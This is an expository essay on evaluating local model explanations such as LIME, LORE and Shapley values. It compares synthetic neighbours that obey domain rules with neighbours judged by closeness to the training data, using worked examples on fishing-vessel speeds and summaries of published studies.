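# Evaluating explanations for human experts: domain-plausible synthetic data or the training distribution

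## Local explanations, synthetic neighbours and two standards of realism

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a particular prediction, such as why it refused a loan or labelled part of a ship's voyage as trawling. People want these explanations because many models, especially neural networks, have too many parameters for anyone to follow a prediction by reading the model itself. A common workaround is to treat the model as a black box, invent cases similar to the real one, and observe how the predictions change. The invented cases are called a synthetic neighbourhood.

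Some of those invented cases could never occur, and a doctor or fisheries officer who receives an explanation based on such cases has reason to question its value. One remedy is to require that invented cases resemble the model's training data. Another is to require only that they obey the rules of the domain as experts know them. The two requirements often give the same result, but not always.

### How LIME explains a prediction

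*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). In its opening example, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with what they know about flu. LIME is old for the field but still widely used. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, found that more than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025.

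LIME works in five steps.

1. Perturb the case. For a text, LIME deletes random words. For an image, it greys out random patches. For a row in a table, it draws new values for the features, which are the columns of the table.
2. Query the model on every perturbed case and record its answers.
3. Weight each perturbed case by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the recorded answers, so that errors on close cases cost more than errors on distant ones. This simple model is the surrogate model, and in LIME it is usually a linear formula with a handful of terms.
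5. Read off the surrogate's weights. A large positive weight on "headache" means that, near this patient, headache pushes the prediction towards flu.

In symbols, let *f* be the original model, *x* the case to explain, *z* a perturbed case and *z′* a string of ones and zeros that records which parts of *x* survive in *z*. LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

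Here *D* is a distance, σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is, and Ω penalises surrogates too complicated for a person to read. A case at distance σ gets a weight of about 0.37, and a case twice as far away gets less than 0.02.

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how LIME's default software handles tabular data when all the features are continuous. It divides each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To invent a case, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve confined to that bin, with the mean and variance of the training values there. The surrogate receives only whether each new value fell into the same bin as the original value. On average, an invented case shares a bin with the original on a quarter of its features, so locality comes almost entirely from the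 weights in step 3. The procedure uses the training data only as summaries of single features, so the sampling does not preserve relationships between features, such as two that always rise together.

LIME's list of weights is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for the prediction. Another family of attributions uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A rule-based explanation states conditions, such as "if the median speed is below 3 knots and the port is far away, then trawling". The method LORE reads such rules from a small decision tree that it fits to synthetic neighbours. A counterfactual is a changed version of the case that receives a different prediction. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, give the example of an applicant who is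 refused a two-year loan of $5,000 and learns that a request for $4,500 over one year would have succeeded.

### How impossible cases arise

*Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI* (Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2025) uses records of fishing vessels that summarise a boat's speed over three hours by its minimum, first quartile, median and third quartile. One real trawling record has the values 0.91, 2.37, 2.49 and 2.78 knots. By definition, each value must be at least as large as the one before it, so no boat can have a median speed below its first quartile.

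Suppose a generator draws the four numbers independently from one continuous range. Four different numbers can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely, and only one is right, so about 4% of the invented records describe something a boat could do. The real share depends on the generator. A method that samples each feature from its own range will usually do better than 4% because minimum speeds tend to be lower than third quartiles, but it still doesn't enforce the order.

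Changing one number at a time doesn't solve the problem either. If the other three values of the trawling record stay fixed, a new median must fall between 2.37 and 2.78 knots. Speeds in these data reach about 22 knots, and a uniform draw from zero to 22 falls in that interval less than 2% of the time.

The model still returns a prediction for an impossible record, and LIME fits the surrogate to that prediction along with the others. Vessel speeds are one example of impossible data, and *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R package NPBayesImputeCat* (2020) lists others from medical and household records: a dead patient with a pulse, a son older than his biological father, a child under five with a doctorate. Each value is ordinary on its own. A generator can avoid such records by applying a hard constraint, a rule that every synthetic case must satisfy, and correcting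 or discarding any case that breaks it.

### Near the data, or possible in the domain

The training distribution is the pattern of values and combinations of values in the data the model learned from. The data manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie, and a point outside it is off-manifold. Researchers can't observe the manifold directly, so they estimate it from a sample, usually the training data. Gaps in the sample tend to become gaps in the estimate.

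A case is domain-plausible if it is consistent with what experts consider possible, whether or not the training data contain one like it. The vessel speeds illustrate the difference. If each set of four speeds is a point in a four-dimensional cube, the correctly ordered sets fill one twenty-fourth of the cube. The speeds of real fishing boats presumably fill a much smaller part of that region, since boats do not do everything the ordering allows.

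The literature has names for something close to this distinction. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), a review of methods for showing people how they could reverse an automated decision, sorts definitions of plausibility into three types. Domain-consistency means that each value is admissible for its feature. Density-consistency means that the case is likely given the observed data, and so close to the manifold. Prototypical consistency means that the case is in the dataset or near a typical member of it. Domain-consistency is weaker than domain plausibility because it concerns only the range of each feature. For example, a minimum speed of 9 knots and a median of 3 knots are each admissible, but only a rule relating the two features excludes the impossible combination.

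The two standards give the same result in many cases. The trawling record above is plausible, and records like it are common in the training data. A record whose minimum speed exceeds its median is impossible, and it will not appear in any dataset whose statistics were computed correctly. The standards differ on records that are plausible but rare or missing in the training data, and on records that appear there but are wrong.

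Tang, Lu and Feng (2025), in *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, measured how much a sample can leave out. Researchers who simulate populations for transport planning call a combination of attributes a sampling zero if it exists in the population but not in the sample, and a structural zero if it cannot exist. Tang and colleagues took South Korean travel surveys covering 1,066,319 people, described each person by 13 attributes such as age band, income and means of commuting, and drew a random 5% sample. The full data contained 264,005 distinct combinations, of which 30,820 (11.67%) appeared in the sample. These accounted for 56.35% of the people, and the other 44% had combinations that were missing from the sample.

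That figure should be read with caution, because an exact match on 13 attributes is a strict test. Someone who differs from a sampled person by one age band would still lie close to the data by any sensible measure of distance, so the result does not show that 44% of Koreans lie off the manifold. It does show that a combination of attributes can be missing from the data and still be possible. Treating such combinations as impossible can do harm. As *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) points out, if a model uses ethnicity, the data may be densest around the majority, and a method restricted to dense regions may then give members of minorities worse explanations.

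Ship data also provide an example of a case that is present in the data but wrong. Vessels broadcast their position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The tanker records used in *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) include speeds of up to 102 knots, even for moored ships. These top speeds probably come from a code rather than a measurement, since a recorded speed of 102.3 knots means that the speed is unavailable, as *Predicting Barge Presence and Quantity on Inland Waterways using Vessel Tracking Data* (2025) explains. Training a model on such records without cleaning them puts 102-knot tankers into the training distribution. A synthetic neighbour with that speed is then realistic by the standard of closeness to the data, although any sailor would reject it.

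The boundary of domain plausibility is also imprecise. According to *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019), some combinations treated as "impossible" in population modelling are really very unlikely ones that the modeller has chosen to exclude. The speed-order rule is safe because it follows from definitions. One of Cappuccio and colleagues' generators also had a rule that high speed cannot occur with a highly curved track, but that rule is a generalisation about how fishing boats behave, and an odd manoeuvre might break it.

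It therefore helps to ask what an author means by "plausible". Delaney and colleagues found that designers of counterfactual methods used the word to mean close to the original case, representative of the data, or similar to a typical member of the other class. By 2022 there were more than a hundred such methods. Most claims that their counterfactuals were plausible rested on intuition, and only about 7% of the methods had been specifically tested with users.

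### Faithfulness and expert alignment

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Expert alignment is how far an explanation agrees with the reasoning of domain experts. These measures compare the explanation with different things, so there is no general reason to expect an explanation that scores high on one to score high on the other.

Definitions of faithfulness vary in strictness. Ribeiro and colleagues ask that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (Bobek and Nalepa, 2023) uses a narrower definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it gives the same prediction as the model for that case. This is a weak requirement, because a surrogate can match the model's prediction for one patient and still be wrong about which symptoms would change it.

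An explanation can be faithful to a model and still look absurd to an expert. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The explanation was valuable because it revealed reasoning that no student of religion would use. Garreau and von Luxburg recount a more serious case, in which a model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, probably because asthmatic patients had received the quickest treatment. Doctors know that asthma is a danger in pneumonia, so a faithful explanation of that model has to conflict with medical knowledge.

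The reverse failure, a plausible explanation that misdescribes the model, is harder to catch. If LIME had listed only words about belief and scripture for the newsgroup classifier, experts would have accepted a false explanation.

Domain knowledge can produce this failure by accident, depending on how the generator uses it. A hard constraint on inputs, like the speed order, rules out impossible cases without changing the model's answers. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia exist, so a hard constraint would not hide the model's strange answer about them. A soft constraint, which makes some changes to a case more likely than others, is riskier. If a generator mostly varies the features that experts consider important and rarely changes "Posting", the surrogate has little evidence for giving "Posting" any weight.

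### Four jobs for reference data

Reference data for an explanation can have four uses: fitting the surrogate, scoring the explanation, providing the cases that experts see, and judging how realistic the neighbours are. It is easy to use one dataset for all four without noticing, even though rule-abiding synthetic cases might be a good replacement for training data in one use and a poor one in another.

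Fitting a local explanation requires many points near the case, including some for which the model gives different predictions. Real data are often too sparse there, so LIME generates its points. Bobek and Nalepa object that generated points can produce what they call phantom branches, which are based only on generated cases and cover no real data. They found such branches in the trees fitted by LORE and a similar method, EXPLAN. Counterfactuals read from these branches can seem counterintuitive to an expert. Their own method fits mainly to clusters of real data and uses generated cases only as a supplement. Phantom branches are a clear fault if the generated cases are impossible. If the cases are merely missing from the dataset, however, a branch that covers them may correctly describe what the model would do.

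Ribeiro and colleagues propose to estimate faithfulness on the same perturbed cases used to fit the explanation. The score then covers whatever mixture of possible and impossible cases the generator produced. With four speeds drawn independently from one range, 23 in every 24 scored cases would describe boats that cannot exist, before any weighting by closeness. Scoring on training data avoids this problem but includes the recording errors. Including them may even be useful, because an evaluation confined to sensible speeds will never reveal whether the model has learned to treat 102 knots as a signal.

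The argument for domain plausibility is simplest when experts have to consider the cases themselves, as they do with counterfactuals. Telling a fisheries officer that "the prediction would change if the median speed fell below the first quartile" gives the officer nothing to think about, because a median can't be lower than the first quartile. But the officer may want to ask about a possible case that is missing from the data.

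Researchers most often use the training data as the standard for judging synthetic neighbours. In *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019) tested statistically, for each of 717 newsgroup messages, whether LIME's perturbed versions came from the same distribution as the nearest training messages. The test found a difference for 417 messages when it used two samples per message, and for all 717 when it used 20 or more. Such a test becomes more sensitive with more samples, so the result for all 717 establishes that a difference exists but is weaker evidence of how large it is. The test also cannot distinguish impossible neighbours from merely unusual ones. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström suggest drawing neighbours from nearby training cases instead, which would remove the difference by excluding every case that is not in the training data.

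Cappuccio and colleagues also used training data as the standard, even though they built their neighbours from expert rules. They reasoned that neighbours which agree with expert knowledge should also agree with the training distribution. That is fair for an ordinary trawling record. But their data cover 71 boats over six months, so a generator would be penalised for producing a movement that experts would accept but none of those boats made.

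## Theory of explanations that query a model on unreal inputs

A LIME explanation depends on several settings, including the bins, the distance measure and the width of the neighbourhood, so it is hard to say how much harm the unreal inputs do. Shapley values also rely on unreal inputs, but most of the trouble comes from one choice, whose effect can be worked out by hand in small examples. Much of the theoretical argument about unreal inputs has therefore been about Shapley values.

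### Shapley values and missing features

When researchers apply Lloyd Shapley's rule, which dates from 1953, to a prediction, the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between this prediction and the model's average prediction. Suppose someone reveals the features of a case one at a time, in random order, and notes how far the expected prediction moves at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average movement at its step over all possible orders. For *n* features,

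$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all features, and the value function *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before feature *i*.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four axioms that only this rule satisfies. The credits add up to the whole gap. The credits for a weighted sum of games are the weighted sum of the credits for each game. A feature that never changes *v* gets no credit, and two features that always change *v* by the same amount get equal credit. The axioms determine the credits for a given *v*, but not which *v* to use.

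Most models need a value for every feature, so someone has to decide what to feed in for the missing ones. The interventional version keeps the known features of the case and draws the others from the data without regard to the known ones:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The conditional version draws the missing features only from cases that share the known values:

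$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

The interventional version is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the conditional version is also called "observational" or "on-manifold". The two coincide when the features are independent, but otherwise they generally differ. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential choice in the procedure.

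The interventional version can produce impossible cases because it combines values from different records. Frye, Rowat and Feige point out that in census data, it may combine "never married" from the case being explained with "husband" from another record.

Papers disagree on which version is the norm. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional value function the most common, whereas *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Software defaults probably matter more in practice. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for models made of decision trees, default to the interventional version. Users who keep that default get explanations based on spliced records.

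### Two models that agree on every real case

Suppose two features always agree in a dataset, both +1 in half the records and both −1 in the other half. They could be a fishing boat's median and minimum speed over three hours, coded +1 for fast and −1 for slow with the same cut-off, if every boat in the dataset happened to keep a steady pace. A model computes a score from them that is positive if the boat seems to be travelling and negative if it seems to be fishing.

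Model *f* returns *x*₁, the median, and model *g* returns *x*₁ + 3(*x*₁ − *x*₂). Since *x*₁ equals *x*₂ in every real record, *f* and *g* always return the same value on real data, so automatic scoring on that data cannot distinguish them. They differ on mixed cases. At (1, −1), *f* returns 1 and *g* returns 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. At (−1, 1), *f* returns −1 and *g* returns −7.

Both models return 1 for the case (1, 1). The average score is 0, so an explanation of this case has to divide a gap of 1.

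In the interventional version, knowing that *x*₁ = 1 leaves *x*₂ equally likely to be +1 or −1. Model *f* returns 1 either way, while *g* returns 1 or 7, averaging 4. If only *x*₂ = 1 is known, *f* returns 1 or −1, averaging 0, and *g* returns 1 or −7, averaging −3.

In the conditional version, *x*₁ = 1 implies *x*₂ = 1 and vice versa. This leaves only (1, 1) to query, so the value is 1 for both models once either feature is known.

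| Known features | *f*, interventional | *g*, interventional | *f* and *g*, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two movements:

- For *f*, the interventional value of *x*₁ is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1, and that of *x*₂ is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.
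- For *g*, the interventional value of *x*₁ is ½(4 − 0) + ½(1 − (−3)) = 4, and that of *x*₂ is ½(−3 − 0) + ½(1 − 4) = −3.
- For both models, the conditional value of each feature is ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½.

The interventional values are (1, 0) for *f* and (4, −3) for *g*, and the conditional values are (½, ½) for both. Each pair adds up to 1, so the sums give no reason to prefer either method. The interventional values match the coefficients in the formulas, since *g* is 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The conditional values match neither formula because they reflect the data, in which either speed alone is enough to know the score.

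### The case for staying on the manifold

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue that two models that behave identically on all real data should get identical explanations. Real features usually obey constraints, such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0 here, and adding a multiple of a constraint to a model changes none of its predictions on real data. In the example, the model *x*₁ + *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) has interventional values (1 + *k*, −*k*), so the choice of *k* can give the median any credit, including none, while the conditional values stay at (½, ½). So a model that behaves differently on real and perturbed inputs can get an interventional explanation that misdescribes how it treats real cases.

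The problem doesn't require features to agree perfectly. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, consider two features that are noisy copies of the same hidden quantity, plus an independent third. Their models have the form (1 + α)*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂ + *x*₃. As the noise shrinks, the models' predictions on real data converge, and so do their conditional values, but the interventional values of the first two features remain (1 + α)*x*₁ and (1 − α)*x*₂. If both features are close to 1, they receive credits of about (1, 1) when α = 0 and about (2, 0) when α = 1. In a more extreme construction, the model's predictions on real data shrink towards zero while its interventional values grow without limit.

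Miroshnikov and colleagues worked at a US lender, and US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. If a lender retrains its model, the stated reasons could change even though the decisions barely do. That seems to me a better reason to worry than any contrived model, since retraining is routine.

A simpler objection from Frye and colleagues is that the model was never trained on spliced records, so its outputs on them may be arbitrary, which would make an explanation that averages over those outputs arbitrary too. They tested the effect on 10,000 synthetic records of 20 numbers each. In 99% of the records, every number was a noisy reading of one hidden bit, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five numbers clustered around the opposite bit. A standard outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly. They counted an explanation of an outlier as correct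 if the first five features received the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations failed this test about a quarter of the time at the lowest noise level and two-thirds of the time at the highest, while conditional explanations failed far less often.

The experiment shows that splicing can ruin an explanation, but it is weaker evidence that models perform badly on spliced records. Splicing a record with hidden bit 0 into one with hidden bit 1 produces mutually inconsistent values, and the detector correctly flagged many of these splices as outliers. The explanations failed because they used these outliers as the background for explaining another outlier.

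The conditional values also had an advantage they would lack in practice, because Frye and colleagues had written the data distribution themselves and could sample from it directly. A user has to estimate it for every possible set of known features. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a flaw in the most obvious estimate, which averages the predictions for all records that share the known values. If each value in the case is unique in the dataset, as often happens with continuous measurements, the only matching record is the case itself, so the estimate jumps to the final prediction as soon as one feature is known. The first known feature gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often, so all features get the same Shapley value whatever the model does. Better estimators exist, but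 they introduce errors of their own into the explanation.

### True to the model or true to the data

The main reply to the manifold argument is that conditional values give credit to features the model never uses. Model *f* does not use the minimum speed, yet the minimum speed gets half the credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and left out body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses, but its interventional credit was zero.

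This breaks an axiom called Dummy, which requires that a feature get no credit if changing it never changes the model's output. Dummy isn't one of Shapley's four axioms, which concern *v*. Under the conditional version, an unused feature can change *v* by carrying information about a used one. Whether crediting such a feature is a fault depends on the question. An auditor may want this kind of credit to learn whether a lender's model relies indirectly on ethnicity, even though ethnicity is not an input.

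Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. In the first of their two examples, they trained a logistic regression on loan records to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them with their average values in that order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much further with the interventional ranking.

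That result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model with weights β and feature means μ, the interventional value of feature *i* is β*ᵢ*(*xᵢ* − μ*ᵢ*), which is exactly how much the output falls when someone sets that feature to its mean. The log odds of a logistic regression are linear, so the test favors the quantity that the interventional value measures. The result still usefully illustrates what an applicant can do with such values, provided that the applicant can change one feature without changing the others.

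The second example favours conditional values instead. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the Lasso had dropped. A biologist looking for genes worth testing cares little about the quirks of one fitted model. However, replacing the Lasso with a model that spreads weight across correlated genes also improved the interventional values, so changing the explanation was not the only remedy.

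An experiment by Frye and colleagues shows how closely conditional values can track the data. They trained a random forest to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on every subset of the ten, 1,024 in all, and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of those forests. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single original forest, averaged over the data. Frye and colleagues count this in favour of conditional values, since the values show which features predict the outcome. But it also means that the closer a model is to the best possible predictor, the less its conditional values depend on how it computes its answers. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) goes further and estimates attributions from the data and the predictions without querying the model, so methods like it could not distinguish *f* from *g*.

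Rules of thumb don't settle which values to use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests interventional values for sparse models and conditional values for models with highly correlated inputs. Model *f* fits both descriptions, since it uses only one of its two features and they are perfectly correlated.

Causal knowledge can sometimes decide the question. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases its values on what would happen to the other features if someone changed one of them in the world. If two features have a common cause and neither affects the other, changing one does not change the other, and for a linear model the causal values equal the interventional ones. If each feature influences the other, the causal values equal the conditional ones. Both cases can produce the same correlation, so someone who knows the domain has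 to say which one applies.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit, included a variant that draws each missing feature separately, so that even the missing features no longer fit together. This variant produces more impossible cases than the ordinary interventional version, yet the audit reports that analysts rated it the clearest. Their rating is evidence of how readable the explanations were, but only weak evidence of whether they were right.

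### Density weights and restricted regions

Two proposals are meant to account for both the model and the data. Yeh and colleagues base theirs on the observation that even exact conditional values can be sensitive to the model's behaviour where data are scarce. If the known features have a rare combination of values, the conditional value is an average over only the cases with that combination, so the whole average can come from a region with hardly any data.

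Their remedy, Joint Baseline Shapley, multiplies the model's output by the density *p* of the data at the point of the query. Missing features take their values from a fixed baseline case *x*′:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})\;p(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

An impossible splice has density zero, so it contributes nothing. In the two-model example, with a baseline of (−1, −1) and probabilities in place of densities, the value is −½ with no features known, 0 with either one known and ½ with both. Each feature gets an attribution of ½ for both *f* and *g*.

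In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) object that this explains the product of the model and the density instead of the model itself. In their example, the model is exp(*x*₁²/2) and the two features are independent and normally distributed. The density is proportional to exp(−*x*₁²/2 − *x*₂²/2), so *x*₁ cancels out of the product. In the version that averages over many baselines, *x*₁ therefore gets a value of zero for every case, although it is the only feature the model uses.

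Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, draws missing features as the interventional version does but discards every draw that falls outside a chosen region *Z*:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\;X\in Z\bigr]$$

The notation *do* means that someone sets the known features by hand. Because all queries fall inside *Z*, changes to the model outside *Z* have no effect. If two models differ by at most δ inside *Z*, their value functions also differ by at most δ. Taufiq and colleagues prove that none of the earlier value functions they consider has such a guarantee, even if the bound is a larger multiple of δ.

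One experiment tested the idea on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true function equal to *x*₁. A second model was equal to *x*₁ inside an estimated region meant to hold 99.9% of the data, and to *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ outside it. The measure was how often *x*₂ got more credit than *x*₁ across 500 cases explained with each method.

For the unaltered function, which ignores *x*₂, the interventional values never made this mistake. ManifoldShap made it in 4% of cases, the density-weighted values in about 20% and the conditional values in more than 30%. For the altered model, the interventional values ranked *x*₂ first in more than half the cases. ManifoldShap did so in about 10%, the lowest rate of any method.

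Taufiq and colleagues say that the two models cannot be distinguished on the data manifold, and report zero test error for both. Yet if the region holds 99.9% of the data, about one real case in a thousand falls outside it, and a large enough test set should reveal the difference. More importantly, whether an explanation is mistaken depends on which inputs it is meant to cover. The altered model does use *x*₂ outside the region, so an explanation that gives *x*₂ credit is wrong about the model's behaviour on ordinary data but not about the model as a whole. The 4% error on the unaltered function comes from ignoring inputs outside the region. A larger region brings ManifoldShap closer to the interventional values, and a smaller one makes it more robust.

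In the two-model example, ManifoldShap does no better than the conditional version if *Z* contains only the two kinds of record in the data. It then discards every mixed case and returns (½, ½) for both models, giving half the credit to a feature that *f* ignores. It can do better only if the correlation is imperfect.

### Cases that experts accept and the data lack

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if knowing it narrows down the functions that the model could be computing. For simple step functions on a grid that the data fill, interventional Shapley values are informative because the value at one point constrains the model's outputs elsewhere. When the data lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, the values can be uninformative because one can choose the model's outputs off the manifold to produce any explanation.

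The two-model example shows why. If a model is known to belong to the family *x*₁ + *k*(*x*₁ − *x*₂), interventional values of (4, −3) show that *k* = 3 and therefore that the score at (1, −1) is 7. They add nothing about the model's scores for real boats, which are the same for every *k*. The explanation gives information about cases outside the data, and how useful that is depends on whether those cases can occur.

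A fisheries expert can answer that question, but the model and the training data don't contain the answer. The case (−1, 1) is a boat with a low median speed and a high minimum speed, which is impossible by definition. The case (1, −1) is a boat that moved fast for most of the three hours and slowed down for a while. Any boat could do this, but none in the dataset did, so this is one of the cases that are plausible in the domain but not close to the data.

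At (1, −1), *f* returns 1 and *g* returns 7. This difference matters in practice because it appears when a boat slows down, but the training data cannot reveal it. An evaluation confined to the manifold therefore could not distinguish *f* from *g*.

ManifoldShap can use this knowledge, because Taufiq and colleagues allow *Z* to be any region of interest. Suppose *Z* contains the two recorded cases and (1, −1), but not (−1, 1). If the median is fast, the minimum can be fast or slow, and the average score of *g* is 4. If the minimum is fast, the median must be fast too, and the score is 1. The Shapley values of *g* become ½(4 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 2 for the median and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 4) = −1 for the minimum. The values for *f* stay at (½, ½). The explanations now differ between the two models without using any impossible cases, though the explanation of *f* still gives half the credit to a feature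 that *f* does not use.

But rules about what is possible don't determine how often it happens. The calculation above gives (1, −1) the same weight as (1, 1) because half the boats in the data had a slow minimum. No record supports that weight for boats with a fast median. If the chance of a slow minimum in such boats is *w*, the values of *g* are (½ + 3*w*, ½ − 3*w*). When *w* is one in a hundred, they are (0.53, 0.47), and few readers would notice the difference from *f*. Showing the expert the case itself and its score of 7 avoids the problem because it requires no averaging.

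Recent methods define the admissible region by rules in much this way. *PACE* (2026) does so for counterfactuals, with rules that fix some attributes, let others change in only one direction, and require some changes to be matched by a change elsewhere. *RelShap* (2026) applies stated constraints to Shapley values and measures how often standard estimators encounter what it calls impossible worlds. With the fewest constraints, the average violation rate was between 64% and 74%. Richer constraints raised it, to as much as 93% in some settings, because each added rule can only make more combinations impossible. *RelShap* notes that a high rate doesn't prove the explanations are wrong, since that depends on how the model responds to the impossible cases. The explanations did change, by more than random reordering would explain.

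A possible but unseen case has no recorded outcome. Anyone can still check whether an explanation is faithful there by querying the model at (1, −1) and seeing whether the explanation predicts the model's answer. Judging the model is harder, because nobody recorded whether a boat with a fast median speed and a slow spell was travelling or fishing. The expert has to supply the right answer, and two speeds may not be enough to determine it.

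An expert who can't classify the boat may still know that a slow spell shouldn't make it look seven times as much like a travelling boat as one that never slowed down, which is enough to reject *g*. The expert still can't approve *f*, which returns 1 whether or not the boat slowed down, because if the boat was fishing, both models are wrong.

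## Computational comparisons of ways to generate neighbours

Every method that queries a model on invented cases needs a generator to produce those cases. The generator determines whether the surrogate's data include a fast boat that slows down, or an impossible one whose minimum speed exceeds its median. Researchers have built generators from random changes, evolutionary search, causal models, real records and, more recently, generative AI. Most report that their generator gives better explanations than others do. These reports are hard to compare, because a method usually does best on test cases that resemble the ones its generator produces.

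### Random changes and genetic search

The simplest generator changes each feature at random without regard to the others, as LIME's does. It is fast and needs no knowledge of the domain, but it may put few cases near the decision boundary, where the model's prediction changes. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, designed LORE to put more cases there. They also wanted a method that works for someone who can query a model but has no access to its training data. LORE breeds its neighbours with a genetic algorithm:

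1. Start with 500 identical copies of the case.
2. Score every copy with a fitness function and select the best.
3. Cross over. With probability 0.5, take two of the selected cases and swap their values on two randomly chosen features.
4. Mutate. With probability 0.2, replace some of a case's values with random ones, drawn according to how often each value of that feature occurs in a sample of data.
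5. Query the model on the results, score them again and return to step 2, for ten generations in all.

LORE runs this search twice with different goals. The first run looks for close cases that receive the same prediction as the original:

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z)=I[f(z)=f(x)]+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I[z=x]$$

Here *x* is the original case, *z* is a candidate, *d* is a distance between 0 and 1, and *I* equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An unchanged copy scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the prediction stays the same and 0.9 if it changes. The second run replaces the first condition with *f*(*z*) ≠ *f*(*x*), so a candidate at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the prediction changes.

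LORE then fits a decision tree to all 1,000 cases. The explanation is the path the original case follows through the tree, and the counterfactuals come from the nearest paths that lead to the other prediction. For a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, an example tree gives the rule "deny the loan if the applicant is a clerk, aged at most 25, with an income of at most 900", and one counterfactual is an income above 900.

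Neither fitness function rewards realism. Mutation draws each feature separately, and crossover mixes the features of different cases. If lowering the median speed of the trawling record from 2.49 to 2.30 knots changed the prediction, the second search would give the result a score near 2, even though a median cannot be below the first quartile, which is 2.37 knots in this record.

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about census income, German credit and defendants' predicted risk of reoffending, with three kinds of model for each. One alternative method used the 100 real records nearest to the case being explained. Trees fitted to LORE's neighbours had an average fidelity of 0.993, against 0.855 for trees fitted to the real records. Fidelity here measures how closely the tree matches the model on the same cases used to fit the tree. A thousand cases packed around one point are easier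 to fit than a hundred scattered ones, so this gap is weak evidence about which explanations are right.

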